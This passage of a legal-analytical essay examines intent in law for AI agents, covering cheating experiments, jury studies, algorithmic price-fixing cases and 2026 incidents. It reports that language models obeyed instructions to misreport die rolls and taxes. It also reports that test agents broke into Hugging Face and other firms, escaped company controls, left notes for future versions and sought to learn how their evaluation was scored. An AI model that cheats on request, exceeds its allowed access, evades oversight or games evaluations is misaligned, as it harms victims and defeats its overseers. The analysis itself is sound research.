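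In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for an AI model. By the participants' own account, about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, a share similar to that with explicit rules. The researchers found no evidence that people asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. The form of the instruction seems to have mattered more than whether a human or an AI model received it.

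Another 975 people then received the instructions and could earn a bonus for doing what the writer wanted. Many still refused to cheat. The AI models seldom refused. When the writer wanted every roll reported as a six, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79% of the time. The difference remained when the researchers gave people the instructions meant for machines and gave machines those meant for people.

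The same team repeated the experiment with a tax game. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, declared their income, and paid a 35% tax on the declared amount, which went to the Red Cross. This time people asked machines to cheat slightly more than they asked humans to. On average they wanted an AI model to declare 82.9% of their income and a human agent to declare 85.0%. The models followed about 60% of the instructions to cheat fully. Across the two games, human agents followed about 25% to 40% of such instructions.

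A human employee who refuses an order to lie stops the fraud, warns the boss that it is wrong, and may later testify about it. A firm loses these safeguards when it gives the order to a machine that obeys, although the machine's logs may preserve the order.

The researchers also tried adding warnings. After a general reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, three of the four models still cheated in most of the die-roll trials. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best on all four. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may respond differently. If they don't, a trading firm would gain little from telling its agent to act with integrity and more from forbidding it to place orders it means to cancel. But that ban would also be a written record that somebody at the firm had foreseen spoofing.

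People can also delegate by choosing an agent without giving it instructions. In a supplementary experiment, participants saw how various agents had reported earlier die rolls and picked one to report for them. They preferred dishonest agents, and they were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Anyone who picks an agent that has reported only sixes knows what it does, even without telling it to lie. A firm would have similar knowledge if it chose between trading models after seeing how each one made its money, but not if it saw only the profits.

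People also delegate to other people to avoid doing something unpleasant themselves. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an older experiment in which people could choose another person to share out money on their behalf, and tended to choose whoever would give the least away. The paper's own experiment shows that delegating to machines does not always make people behave worse. Its participants played a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, and delegating to artificial agents made them more cooperative.

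### Whether people think a machine can know or lie

According to *Contrasting Guilty Minds*, a defendant's culpability under US criminal law can change significantly depending on whether jurors describe the defendant as acting "knowingly" or "recklessly". Several experiments have tested whether people apply such words to machines.

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 online participants one of 12 versions of a story about a farm. Jarvis, who manages the potato fields, uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is a human employee, a company, or a robot with AI that can make its own decisions. Jarvis either knows about the pollution or does not, and either many people fall ill or heavy rain prevents any harm.

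Jarvis's knowledge influenced blame much more than the type of agent Jarvis was, with effect sizes of 0.22 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The type of agent had no significant overall effect on how wrong participants thought the action was, or on how strongly they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution or wanted it.

To test whether people were only speaking loosely about the robot, as when someone says a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold, Stuart and Kneer offered weaker wordings, such as that Jarvis merely "had information" about the pollution. Participants did not favor these wordings more for the robot than for the human.

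The story told participants that Jarvis knew, so the result shows only that people accept such a statement about a robot, not that they would infer knowledge from a spreadsheet of cancelled orders. Participants also tended to disagree that Jarvis *wanted* to pollute the water, regardless of what kind of agent Jarvis was. This matters because an offense such as spoofing requires more than knowledge.

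Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. The researchers favour the explanation that real harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible, which would help a prosecutor who wants jurors to blame a person rather than the agent. But the evidence is weak, because the difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not.

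Lying is closer to fraud. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, told 333 participants about Ken, a hotel receptionist who is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot. Ken thinks the manager is in her office but tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. When she was there, 92% of participants said Ken had lied, both when he was a human and when he was a robot. In another version she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was true. About three-quarters or more still said that he intended to deceive, whether he was a human or a robot. The robot received about as much blame as the human. Ashton and Franklin mention their own experiments, which also found only small differences in how people ascribe intent to algorithms.

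These findings suggest that jurors would have little trouble with Diamantis's proposal to ask them what they would conclude if human traders had placed the agent's orders. But a US conviction for a serious crime requires a unanimous jury, and if 92% of the public would call a message a lie, twelve people picked at random would all agree only about 37% of the time before discussing it. Under existing law, jurors would also have to decide what the firm's staff intended, and Kneer did not ask participants about the hotel.

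### Whether the machine takes blame from the company

Kneer and Stuart asked about the company in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*. Their 347 participants read that the farm's robot knew the fertilizer carried a 20% risk of pollution and used it anyway. The simplest version of the robot had no concept of pollution or human health, while two more advanced versions had both concepts and could reason about what people think.

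Participants considered the advanced robots much more reckless than the simple one. They considered the farm somewhat less reckless, and its decision less wrong, when it used an advanced robot. The difference in how much they blamed the farm fell just short of statistical significance. Kneer and Stuart interpret these results as blame moving from the company to the machine. A simpler explanation is that letting a robot choose fertilizers is more careless if the robot has no concept of pollution.

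That explanation works less well for an experiment that made an AI system seem human by giving it a name, an age, a height and a hobby, none of which makes a system safer. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, participants who perceived a more human-like mind in the AI tended to blame it more and the company behind it less.

The closest evidence on companies' legal liability comes from *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues. They ran eight studies, mostly about employers that had discriminated against women in hiring. More than 3,900 people took part, according to a blog summary, *We’re More Comfortable With Discrimination When It Is Done By Algorithms*. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and less likely to find the company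 legally liable.

The reason seems to be that people do not think an algorithm has a prejudiced motive. When they read that its programmers were men at a company known for sexist practices, they were more outraged. US employment law can hold a company liable for a hiring practice with discriminatory effects even if nobody was prejudiced, so participants may have been looking for a motive that the law did not require. Jurors applying a trading rule based on effect might also look for a motive, and judge a firm less harshly because its AI agent had no malice.

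Experiments on how people judge individuals who work with AI give mixed results. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy ran two survey experiments on three representative US samples to test whether a judge's use of an algorithm changes how much people blame the judge, and did not find the changes they had expected. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests* describes a medical malpractice study in which potential jurors favoured doctors who had followed an AI system's advice, even when the advice was wrong. But when a machine hands control back to a person just before an accident, jury-eligible Americans tend to fault that person more than the machine, its developers or the company, even if nobody could have reacted in time. An employee who monitors a trading firm's AI agent could be in a similar position, and might attract more blame than the executives who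 decided to use the agent.

The stories in these experiments are short and usually state what the machine knew. A trial would be more like the example that opens *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI–human teams* (2026), in which an AI model and a loan officer at a bank have been rejecting qualified applicants from a legally protected group. The officer insists she followed the procedure, the vendor argues that its model only made recommendations, and the bank's compliance staff can't find a single decision that caused the harm. Jurors would hear from all three, and a judge would explain what intent means in law. A firm's lawyers would have good reason to describe the agent as an independent decision-maker, perhaps by name, while the prosecutor would do better to describe it as a program whose goal somebody chose.

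## Pricing algorithms in real markets and the law of price-fixing

Lawyers in a price-fixing case usually argue about whether competitors agreed, and seldom about what a machine or its owner wanted. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts have long read those words to cover only joint action, so a shop that raises its price alone, hoping its rival will follow, does not violate Section 1.

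### Agreement in place of intent

An agreement between competitors to fix prices is illegal "per se", so a plaintiff need not prove that it did any harm. Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, explains that once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, courts do not inquire into the parties' intentions either. Courts judge most other business agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Prosecutors must also prove intent, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. U.S. Gypsum* (1978) that criminal antitrust offenses require it. In a price-fixing case, they generally need only prove that the defendant knowingly joined the agreement. The maximum prison sentence is ten years.

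State of mind still matters because it is part of what makes an agreement. In *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel prices in Atlantic City, the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit repeated a standard definition of agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Unlike fraud, which one person can commit alone, price-fixing requires an understanding between at least two parties.

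If the owners of the two shops that sell bottled water for either $3.00 or $2.40 agree over the phone to charge $3.00, they have broken the law, even if one of them later charges $2.40. If each owner instead keeps the price at $3.00 only because the other would retaliate against a cut, customers pay the same price, but neither owner has broken the law. Economists call the second case tacit collusion.

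Competitors rarely write their agreements down, so plaintiffs usually have to prove them with circumstantial evidence. Similar prices alone are not enough, so the Third Circuit also looks for "plus factors", such as a motive to conspire, conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone, and signs of a traditional conspiracy. The first two factors are weaker evidence in a market with a few large sellers, because those sellers can easily watch each other and may avoid price cuts without any agreement.

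Donald Turner, an American law professor, gave the classic defence of this rule in 1962, which was that a court could hardly order a seller to set prices as if it had no rivals. Richard Posner, later the judge in the *Tellabs* case, disagreed in 1969, arguing that courts should treat tacit collusion as a form of agreement. Turner's argument is weaker when software sets the price, because a court could order a firm to remove its rivals' prices from the program's inputs. But that order would also stop the program from matching a rival's discount.

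Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In the *Dyestuffs* case of 1972, the EU's top court described concerted practices as coordination in which firms knowingly substitute cooperation for the risks of competition. Firms may still adapt to what they see their rivals doing.

In *Eturas* (2016), the same court considered a Lithuanian travel-booking platform whose administrator messaged the agencies that used it to announce a 3% limit on online discounts, then changed the software to apply the limit. The court held that a national court could presume that agencies which knew of the message had taken part, unless they had, for example, publicly distanced themselves from it or reported it to the authorities. Sending the message did not by itself prove that an agency had read it. The distinction between sending a message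 and knowing of it would matter to a firm whose AI agent receives a proposal from a rival's agent and never shows it to anyone.

### Four ways for software to keep prices high

The competition law scholars Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke distinguished four situations in their book *Virtual Competition* (2016). The table applies them to the water shops.

| Situation | What the shops do | Is there an agreement? |
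|---|---|---|
| Messenger | The owners agree on $3.00 and use software to keep to it | Yes |
| Hub and spoke | Both shops use the same company's pricing service | It depends on what they agreed, and with whom |
| Predictable agent | Each owner separately installs software that quickly matches any price cut | Usually not |
| Digital eye | Each owner tells a self-learning program to maximise profit, and both programs learn to retaliate | No |

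The predictable agent makes price cuts unprofitable. Suppose the shops open for 12 hours a day, customers arrive steadily, and one shop's software matches any price cut within ten minutes. A rival that drops its price to $2.40 gains about 56 cents in those ten minutes, then loses almost $30 over the rest of the day because both shops are charging $2.40. Ezrachi and Stucke suggest that evidence of anticompetitive intent could matter here, for instance if an owner chose the software to discourage discounts. Such evidence would still not supply the agreement that Section 1 requires.

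The digital eye scenario resembles the laboratory experiments in which pricing programs learned to punish price cuts. It is the clearest example of an intent gap in antitrust law, because the programs' owners neither agreed on a high price nor planned one.

AI agents that email each other, like those in the vending-machine simulations, do not fit neatly into any of the four. If one agent proposes $2.50 and another accepts, the exchange looks like an ordinary cartel, except that no human took part. Section 1 covers contracts, and a plaintiff could cite the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, adopted by nearly every US state, under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. The firms would reply that nobody consciously committed to anything. The plaintiff's argument seems reasonable for a civil claim, which can take away the extra profit without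 blaming a person, but it would not be enough for a criminal conviction, because *Gypsum* requires intent.

### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studied how the software affected margins, the difference between what a station charges for fuel and what it pays for it.

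The researchers did not know which stations had adopted the software, so they inferred it from abrupt, lasting changes in pricing behaviour, such as how many times a day a station changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of these changes happened around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method. But a station whose manager began changing prices more often could be mistaken for an adopter.

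Stations that buy pricing software may also differ from those that don't. A station might adopt it because local demand is growing, in which case its margins would have risen anyway. The researchers therefore used adoption decisions by each brand's headquarters to predict adoption at its stations, since headquarters is less likely to react to conditions around one station.

In a 2020 working paper, Assad and her co-authors found that adopting pricing algorithms raised gas stations' margins by 9%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% if both adopted and did not change if only one did. The published version reports the same pattern and adds that in markets with three stations, margins rose only if all three adopted.

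This pattern makes some innocent explanations less likely. If the software raised margins just by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen at stations with no competitors. Earlier versions of the study also found that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted it, which would fit programs that needed time to learn.

### Rents set with shared software

Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim studied American apartment buildings in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024). Buildings with pricing software raised rents more in good times and cut them more in bad times than other buildings in the same market, as a well-informed landlord would. But rents were also higher where more buildings used the software. Calder-Wang and Kim compared a model in which each owner maximises its own profit with one in which users of the same software coordinate.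 The coordination model fitted the data better and implied an extra markup of about $25 a month per apartment.

In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost renters in buildings that used it an average of $70 a month. The gap between the two estimates shows how much they depend on assumptions about what competitive rents would have been. Single examples are even less reliable. According to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted many of the lawsuits, prosecutors cited a landlord who had raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software. Rents rose in much of the country in those years, so some of that increase would probably have happened anyway.

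### What prices cannot show about purpose

A 28% rise in margins could have several causes that the law treats very differently. Two stations' programs may have learned to retaliate against each other. Managers at two brands may each have chosen a setting that matches rivals' prices. Or both brands may have bought the software from one company that coordinated them. Clark and Ershov (2023), who also worked on the petrol study, discuss this last possibility, the only one of the three that could easily involve an agreement. The petrol researchers knew of no direct evidence that any of the brands or software companies had behaved anticompetitively.

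Prices can rise without any collusion. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023) showed that when some online shops can change prices faster than others, the slower ones have less reason to discount, because they know the faster ones will respond. Researchers in the laboratory could force one program to cut its price and see whether the other punished it, but economists cannot run that test on petrol stations. A regulator could demand the software and run the test, but would still need emails or testimony to find out what the managers expected when they bought it.

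### Topkins, a cartel with software

David Topkins sold posters on Amazon's marketplace. In 2013 he and other sellers agreed to fix the prices of certain posters and to use pricing algorithms to coordinate price changes. Topkins wrote code for his company's software to carry out the agreement. In 2015 he pleaded guilty in the Justice Department's first prosecution of a cartel in an online marketplace and agreed to pay a $20,000 fine.

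This is an example of Ezrachi and Stucke's messenger scenario, and it was an easy case because people had made the agreement before any software ran. If Topkins had told an AI agent only to maximise poster profits, and the agent had arrived at the same prices by watching rivals, prosecutors would have had no agreement to charge.

### The same hotel software in two courts

Casino hotels in Las Vegas and Atlantic City used pricing software from the same company, Cendyn, and guests in both cities sued. Two appeals courts reached opposite results.

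In Las Vegas, the software recommended room prices at least once a day. The guests alleged that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for its recommendations. On appeal, they dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other to follow the recommendations, and relied instead on each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn. They did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another.

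Bea, writing for the Ninth Circuit, accepted that a software licence is an agreement but found that these licences did not restrain competition for hotel rooms. Hotels could reject the recommendations. He compared Cendyn to a research firm that tells several hotels what guests like. Each hotel learns something but still wants to win customers from the others. The hotels' separate decisions to buy the same product were parallel conduct, which is lawful even if each knew what the others were doing.

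The American Antitrust Institute, which favours stricter enforcement, objected that this would exempt shared pricing software from scrutiny even though experts agree it can raise prices. The objection somewhat overstates the ruling, because Bea wrote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared confidential data, and he left open what would happen if a firm gave someone else binding control of its prices. The Supreme Court declined to hear the guests' appeal in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026) reports.

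The Atlantic City guests did allege both an agreement among the hotels and pooled data. According to their complaint, each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its private prices and occupancy figures, knowing that its competitors did the same and that the software used everyone's data to recommend prices. Staff needed special permission to override a recommendation, and Cendyn scored hotels on how often they did so. A Cendyn executive had written about avoiding a "race to the bottom".

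In July 2026 the Third Circuit held that these allegations made an agreement plausible and revived the case. Judge McKee gave particular weight to signs that the hotels had acted against their own interests. Between 2017 and 2019 their occupancy fell by 8% while room revenue rose by about 22%. A casino hotel with empty rooms would normally cut its prices, because guests also gamble. McKee could think of no explanation except collusion for why these hotels did not.

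Each hotel may, however, have had its own reason to care more about room prices, because rooms were bringing in a larger share of revenue. Industry figures that McKee cites show gambling's share of the hotels' revenue falling from about 72% in 2017 to 55% in 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to 19%. Higher room prices may have caused part of that shift. The 90% acceptance rate is also ambiguous because, as Bea pointed out, hotels might follow good advice that often without any agreement.

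A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as an important factor in such cases. Pooling matters because a hotel has little reason to give its private figures to a competitor's adviser unless it expects something in return. The Las Vegas guests' decision to drop their claim of an agreement among hotels was at least as important. Neither court decided what the software did, because judges at this stage assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

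### RealPage and agreements with the software company

RealPage is the largest supplier of software for setting apartment rents in the United States. The Justice Department sued it in August 2024 and later added six large landlords as defendants. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that two of RealPage's products used private data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. The software also had "guardrails" that tended to push rents above the competitive level.

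The government alleges that each landlord agreed with RealPage to share data and to use the software as designed, and that the design aligned competitors' rents. This theory avoids the hardest problem in hub-and-spoke cases, which is proving that the spokes agreed with each other. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), filed in July 2026, adds that landlords understood that the software would likely align rents. The filing concerns Willow Bridge, which manages more than 240,000 apartments.

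Knowing that an effect is likely is a much weaker mental state than aiming at it, and weaker than the virtual certainty that oblique intent requires. If courts accept the theory, a landlord could be liable in a civil case for knowingly joining an arrangement that tends to raise rents, even if it never spoke to a competitor. Bea's reasoning about Cendyn is an obstacle to the theory, because he thought separate licences restrained nothing. The government's best answer is that the RealPage licences required landlords to hand over the data used to price their competitors' apartments.

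RealPage settled in November 2025 without a trial or an admission of wrongdoing, and a judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). With narrow exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data to recommend rents. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Landlords must be free to reject recommendations, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases. A monitor will check compliance for three years.

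The settlement still allows RealPage to use public information, including competitors' advertised rents. If its software learned from those rents that undercutting competitors is never profitable, the settlement's limits on private data would not prevent the software from recommending high rents.

Renters had sued separately. In December 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let most of their case proceed, relying heavily on the allegation that each landlord gave RealPage private data knowing that its competitors had to do the same. But he applied the rule of reason, which would have required the renters to prove harm to competition, and they settled instead. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that the court approved the settlements in October 2026.

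Some government cases continue. In July 2026, the Tennessee court ruled that the attorneys general of four states and the District of Columbia could seek fines and injunctions but not bring claims on behalf of residents covered by the settlements, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that a judge has refused to dismiss Oregon's lawsuit against RealPage. The District of Columbia also has its own case, but a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*. A trial would make the parties produce evidence of what landlords understood when they signed up, which the settlements have left untested.

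### Yardi and the importance of evidence

Cases against Yardi, a competitor of RealPage, show that a claim can look different once lawyers have examined the software. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems*, a federal judge in Seattle ruled in December 2024 that renters had plausibly alleged an agreement. The renters alleged that Yardi invited landlords to exchange private data for recommendations that would raise rents, and that landlords accepted by becoming customers. The judge also held that the per se rule applied, unlike the judge in the Tennessee RealPage case.

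In *Mach v. Yardi Systems*, a similar case in a California state court, the parties went on to gather evidence, including the program's source code. In October 2025 the judge ruled for Yardi before trial because the evidence showed that the software did not use other customers' confidential data to recommend rents.

The source code of a firm's self-learning system might be less conclusive, because it would show which data the system receives but not the strategy it had learned.

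### Laws aimed at shared pricing software

Legislators have begun to regulate the software directly. San Francisco banned certain rent-setting software in 2024, and several other cities followed. In *Algorithmic Pricing Decisions Have Favored Defendants*, Skadden expects new state and local laws to keep changing the rules.

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to all industries. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", defined as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. One provision bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy, which adds little because price-fixing conspiracies were already illegal. Another bans anyone who uses or distributes the algorithm from coercing others to adopt its recommended price, and a plaintiff can rely on this provision without showing that competitors agreed.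 The statute also makes it easier to get a case past its first stage, since a complaint under California's antitrust law no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action.

New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers only rental housing. It applies to software that collects information such as rents or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other terms. A landlord who sets rents on that software's advice can be liable if it acted knowingly or with reckless disregard. The law thus requires proof of knowledge or recklessness instead of an agreement among landlords. Either is easier to prove than a secret agreement, particularly if the software's brochure describes where its data come from. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it violates the First Amendment by restricting even advice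 based on public information.

Neither statute would help the customers of the two water shops if each owner runs a separate self-learning program. New York's law does not cover bottled water. California's covers any product, but only if at least two people use the same algorithm, and the two programs could hold the price at $3.00 while sharing only the instruction to maximise profit.

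## The AI break-ins of 2026 as a test of criminal intent rules

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. No one has shown that a human told them to. Unlawful computer access is a different offense from fraud, but in the United States it also depends on what the defendant knew and intended. The break-ins were therefore the first large test, outside a simulation, of how an intent requirement works when AI agents act without being told to.

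### What the companies disclosed

OpenAI described the intrusion as "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. It happened during an internal evaluation of how well an unreleased model could hack. Kanchwala, in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*, reports that OpenAI counted four victims. METR, the evaluation organisation, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

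Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three organisations during testing. Meta said that a "misconfiguration" had let one of its models reach the internet, where it hacked another company, and Google disclosed something similar. The companies described the hacks as unintended results of testing.

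At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley cited recent attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the SEC and the Australian government (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*).

### What US hacking law requires

The main federal hacking statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. It contains several offenses, and prosecutors must prove different things for each.

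| Offense | State of mind about the access or transmission | State of mind about the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information from a computer | Intentional access without authorization | None |
| Using access to commit fraud | Knowing access without authorization | Intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code or commands | Knowing transmission | Intent to cause damage |
| Recklessly damaging a computer | Intentional access without authorization | Recklessness |
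| Causing damage and loss | Intentional access without authorization | None |

Recklessness is enough for only one of these offenses, and only for the damage. The prosecutor must still prove that the defendant intended the access.

The law originally punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization. Congress changed the word to "intentionally" in 1986 because it did not want to punish people who strayed into someone else's files by mistake. An appeals court recounted this history in *United States v. Morris* (1991). Robert Morris, a Cornell graduate student, had released a program in 1988 that copied itself from computer to computer. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed machines at universities and military sites. He argued that he had not meant to cause damage. The court upheld his conviction because he had meant the program to enter computers he had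 no right to use, and the law did not require intent to cause damage.

Someone who releases software can therefore be guilty even if it causes more harm than they wanted. OpenAI's position is different because its staff did not aim the agents at Hugging Face. The staff presumably wanted the agents to break into practice targets, since the evaluation measured hacking ability, but that intent is not criminal because a company may attack its own practice targets.

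Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to show that the person charged knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). An engineer who watched the agents enter Hugging Face's servers would know those facts even without having read the statute, but one who believed the agents were still attacking practice machines would not.

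The words "at the time" also matter. The breach lasted for days, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. If someone at OpenAI had discovered it on the second day and let the agents continue, a prosecutor could argue that this person intended the later access. That case would be much stronger than one based on the decision to run the test.

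Victims can sue under the same Act, but they must prove the same violation, and they cannot use the Act to sue over negligent software design. If Hugging Face's complaint was that OpenAI had built its test carelessly, it would have to rely on other law, such as ordinary negligence law.

### Lawyers disagree about criminal charges

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies had intended the hacks. He accepted that an agent might do something intentionally but thought it would be hard to attribute the agent's intent to the company. Leonard Bailey, who once led the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. He also doubted that amending it would help, because hacking laws are supposed to apply to every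 technology alike.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argues that only the first company whose agents hacked someone could say it did not know they might do so. He thinks a company that lets it happen again after the third or fourth incident acts at least knowingly.

This argument is strong on foreseeability but weaker on the wording of the statute. A company may know that its agents *can* hack without knowing that they are about to. A laboratory that has already lost control of its agents dozens of times can be practically certain that it will happen again, but practical certainty amounts only to knowledge. Most of the offenses require more than that, and Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the basic access offense. Kajunju himself acknowledged that applying the Act to these hacks could be complicated.

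Michael Zweiback, who used to lead cybercrime prosecutions in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". If an agent escaped and caused substantial damage, prosecutors would have to decide whether to make an example of the company. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is not an obvious choice for such a case, because its one provision on recklessness also requires intentional access.

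Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, hesitantly compared the developers to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison fits civil law well, because under a common-law rule, someone who keeps a dangerous wild animal must pay for the harm it does, however careful they were. But the hacking statute requires intent, and the owner did not intend the tiger to enter anyone's house, so the comparison fits that statute badly.

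Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the OpenAI incidents, the result would "read like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

Ohm's substitution of a human employee shows that the agents did what the offense forbids. But it also adds the missing state of mind, because a human who did these things would have known whose computers they were. The substitution could decide a case only if courts treated an agent's conduct as a human's, as Diamantis proposes.

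Even then, OpenAI might have a defense, because it would be liable only if the agents acted at least partly for its benefit. It could argue that they were like an employee who breaks into another business to find out how his own exam will be marked, and so spoils the exam his employer wanted to give. A prosecutor would reply that the agents were working on a task OpenAI had set and that a high score would please the company.

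Ohm did not claim that the substitution reflects current law. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he told the senators that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, may limit hacking laws, and he urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should use its resources against people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". He said it could not punish someone who had built a model lawfully if a criminal then took it and changed it. That example does not cover the break-ins, since nobody had taken the models from their developers. Patel was also describing priorities rather than interpreting the statute. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke more broadly, saying that the Justice Department would investigate anyone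 associated with AI who violates criminal law.

### What the authorities did instead

No prosecutor had announced charges over the break-ins by early December 2026. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a case, so they could still charge someone over the Hugging Face intrusion until the summer of 2031.

State officials acted first, when 15 attorneys general told OpenAI on 4 August to preserve every record of the incident. The demand covered any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls (Stan 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also asked OpenAI to stop its internal hacking evaluations. The demand for records was probably more useful, because an agent's notes may help to show what it was trying to do, and staff messages from the same days could show whether any human knew.

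Later that month, Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI under the state's consumer protection laws, citing a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". Delaware's justice department has also served an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

Members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*. Hawley, the subcommittee's chair, called the company's conduct "reckless" and asked for internal communications by 1 October. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Hawley also accused OpenAI of giving outside investigators too little information. OpenAI replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

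Hawley's complaint bears on intent because the claim that no human ordered the hacks rests mostly on the companies' own accounts, and METR could examine only what OpenAI let it see. The claim is plausible, since a laboratory has little reason to attack Hugging Face and several laboratories reported similar incidents. But nobody with the power to compel evidence has publicly confirmed it yet.

Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dates from 2 June, more than a month before OpenAI's disclosure. It directs the attorney general to prioritize enforcing three statutes, on identity documents, computer access and wire fraud, against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer". That describes a criminal who sends an agent to break into a bank, but it is doubtful that a laboratory "utilizes" AI for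 illegal access when its agent goes outside the bounds of a test. In any case, an executive order can set prosecutors' priorities but cannot remove an element that Congress put in the offense.

### California's lawsuit

The most ambitious response so far is a civil suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*), and does not accuse the company of hacking. A court can find a business practice unfair without finding that anyone intended harm.

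The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It alleges that the company warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years but left out safeguards while training and testing its models, and ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack. It also accuses OpenAI of deceiving the public about its precautions. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI responded that every major lab faces the same problem and that it had published its findings, notified those affected and strengthened its safeguards.

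The suit does allege that OpenAI "knowingly" tested its technology without adequate safeguards, according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such knowledge may help the nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous. Bonta therefore has to prove that OpenAI knew of a danger, whereas a hacking prosecutor would have to prove that someone meant the agents to enter Hugging Face's computers.

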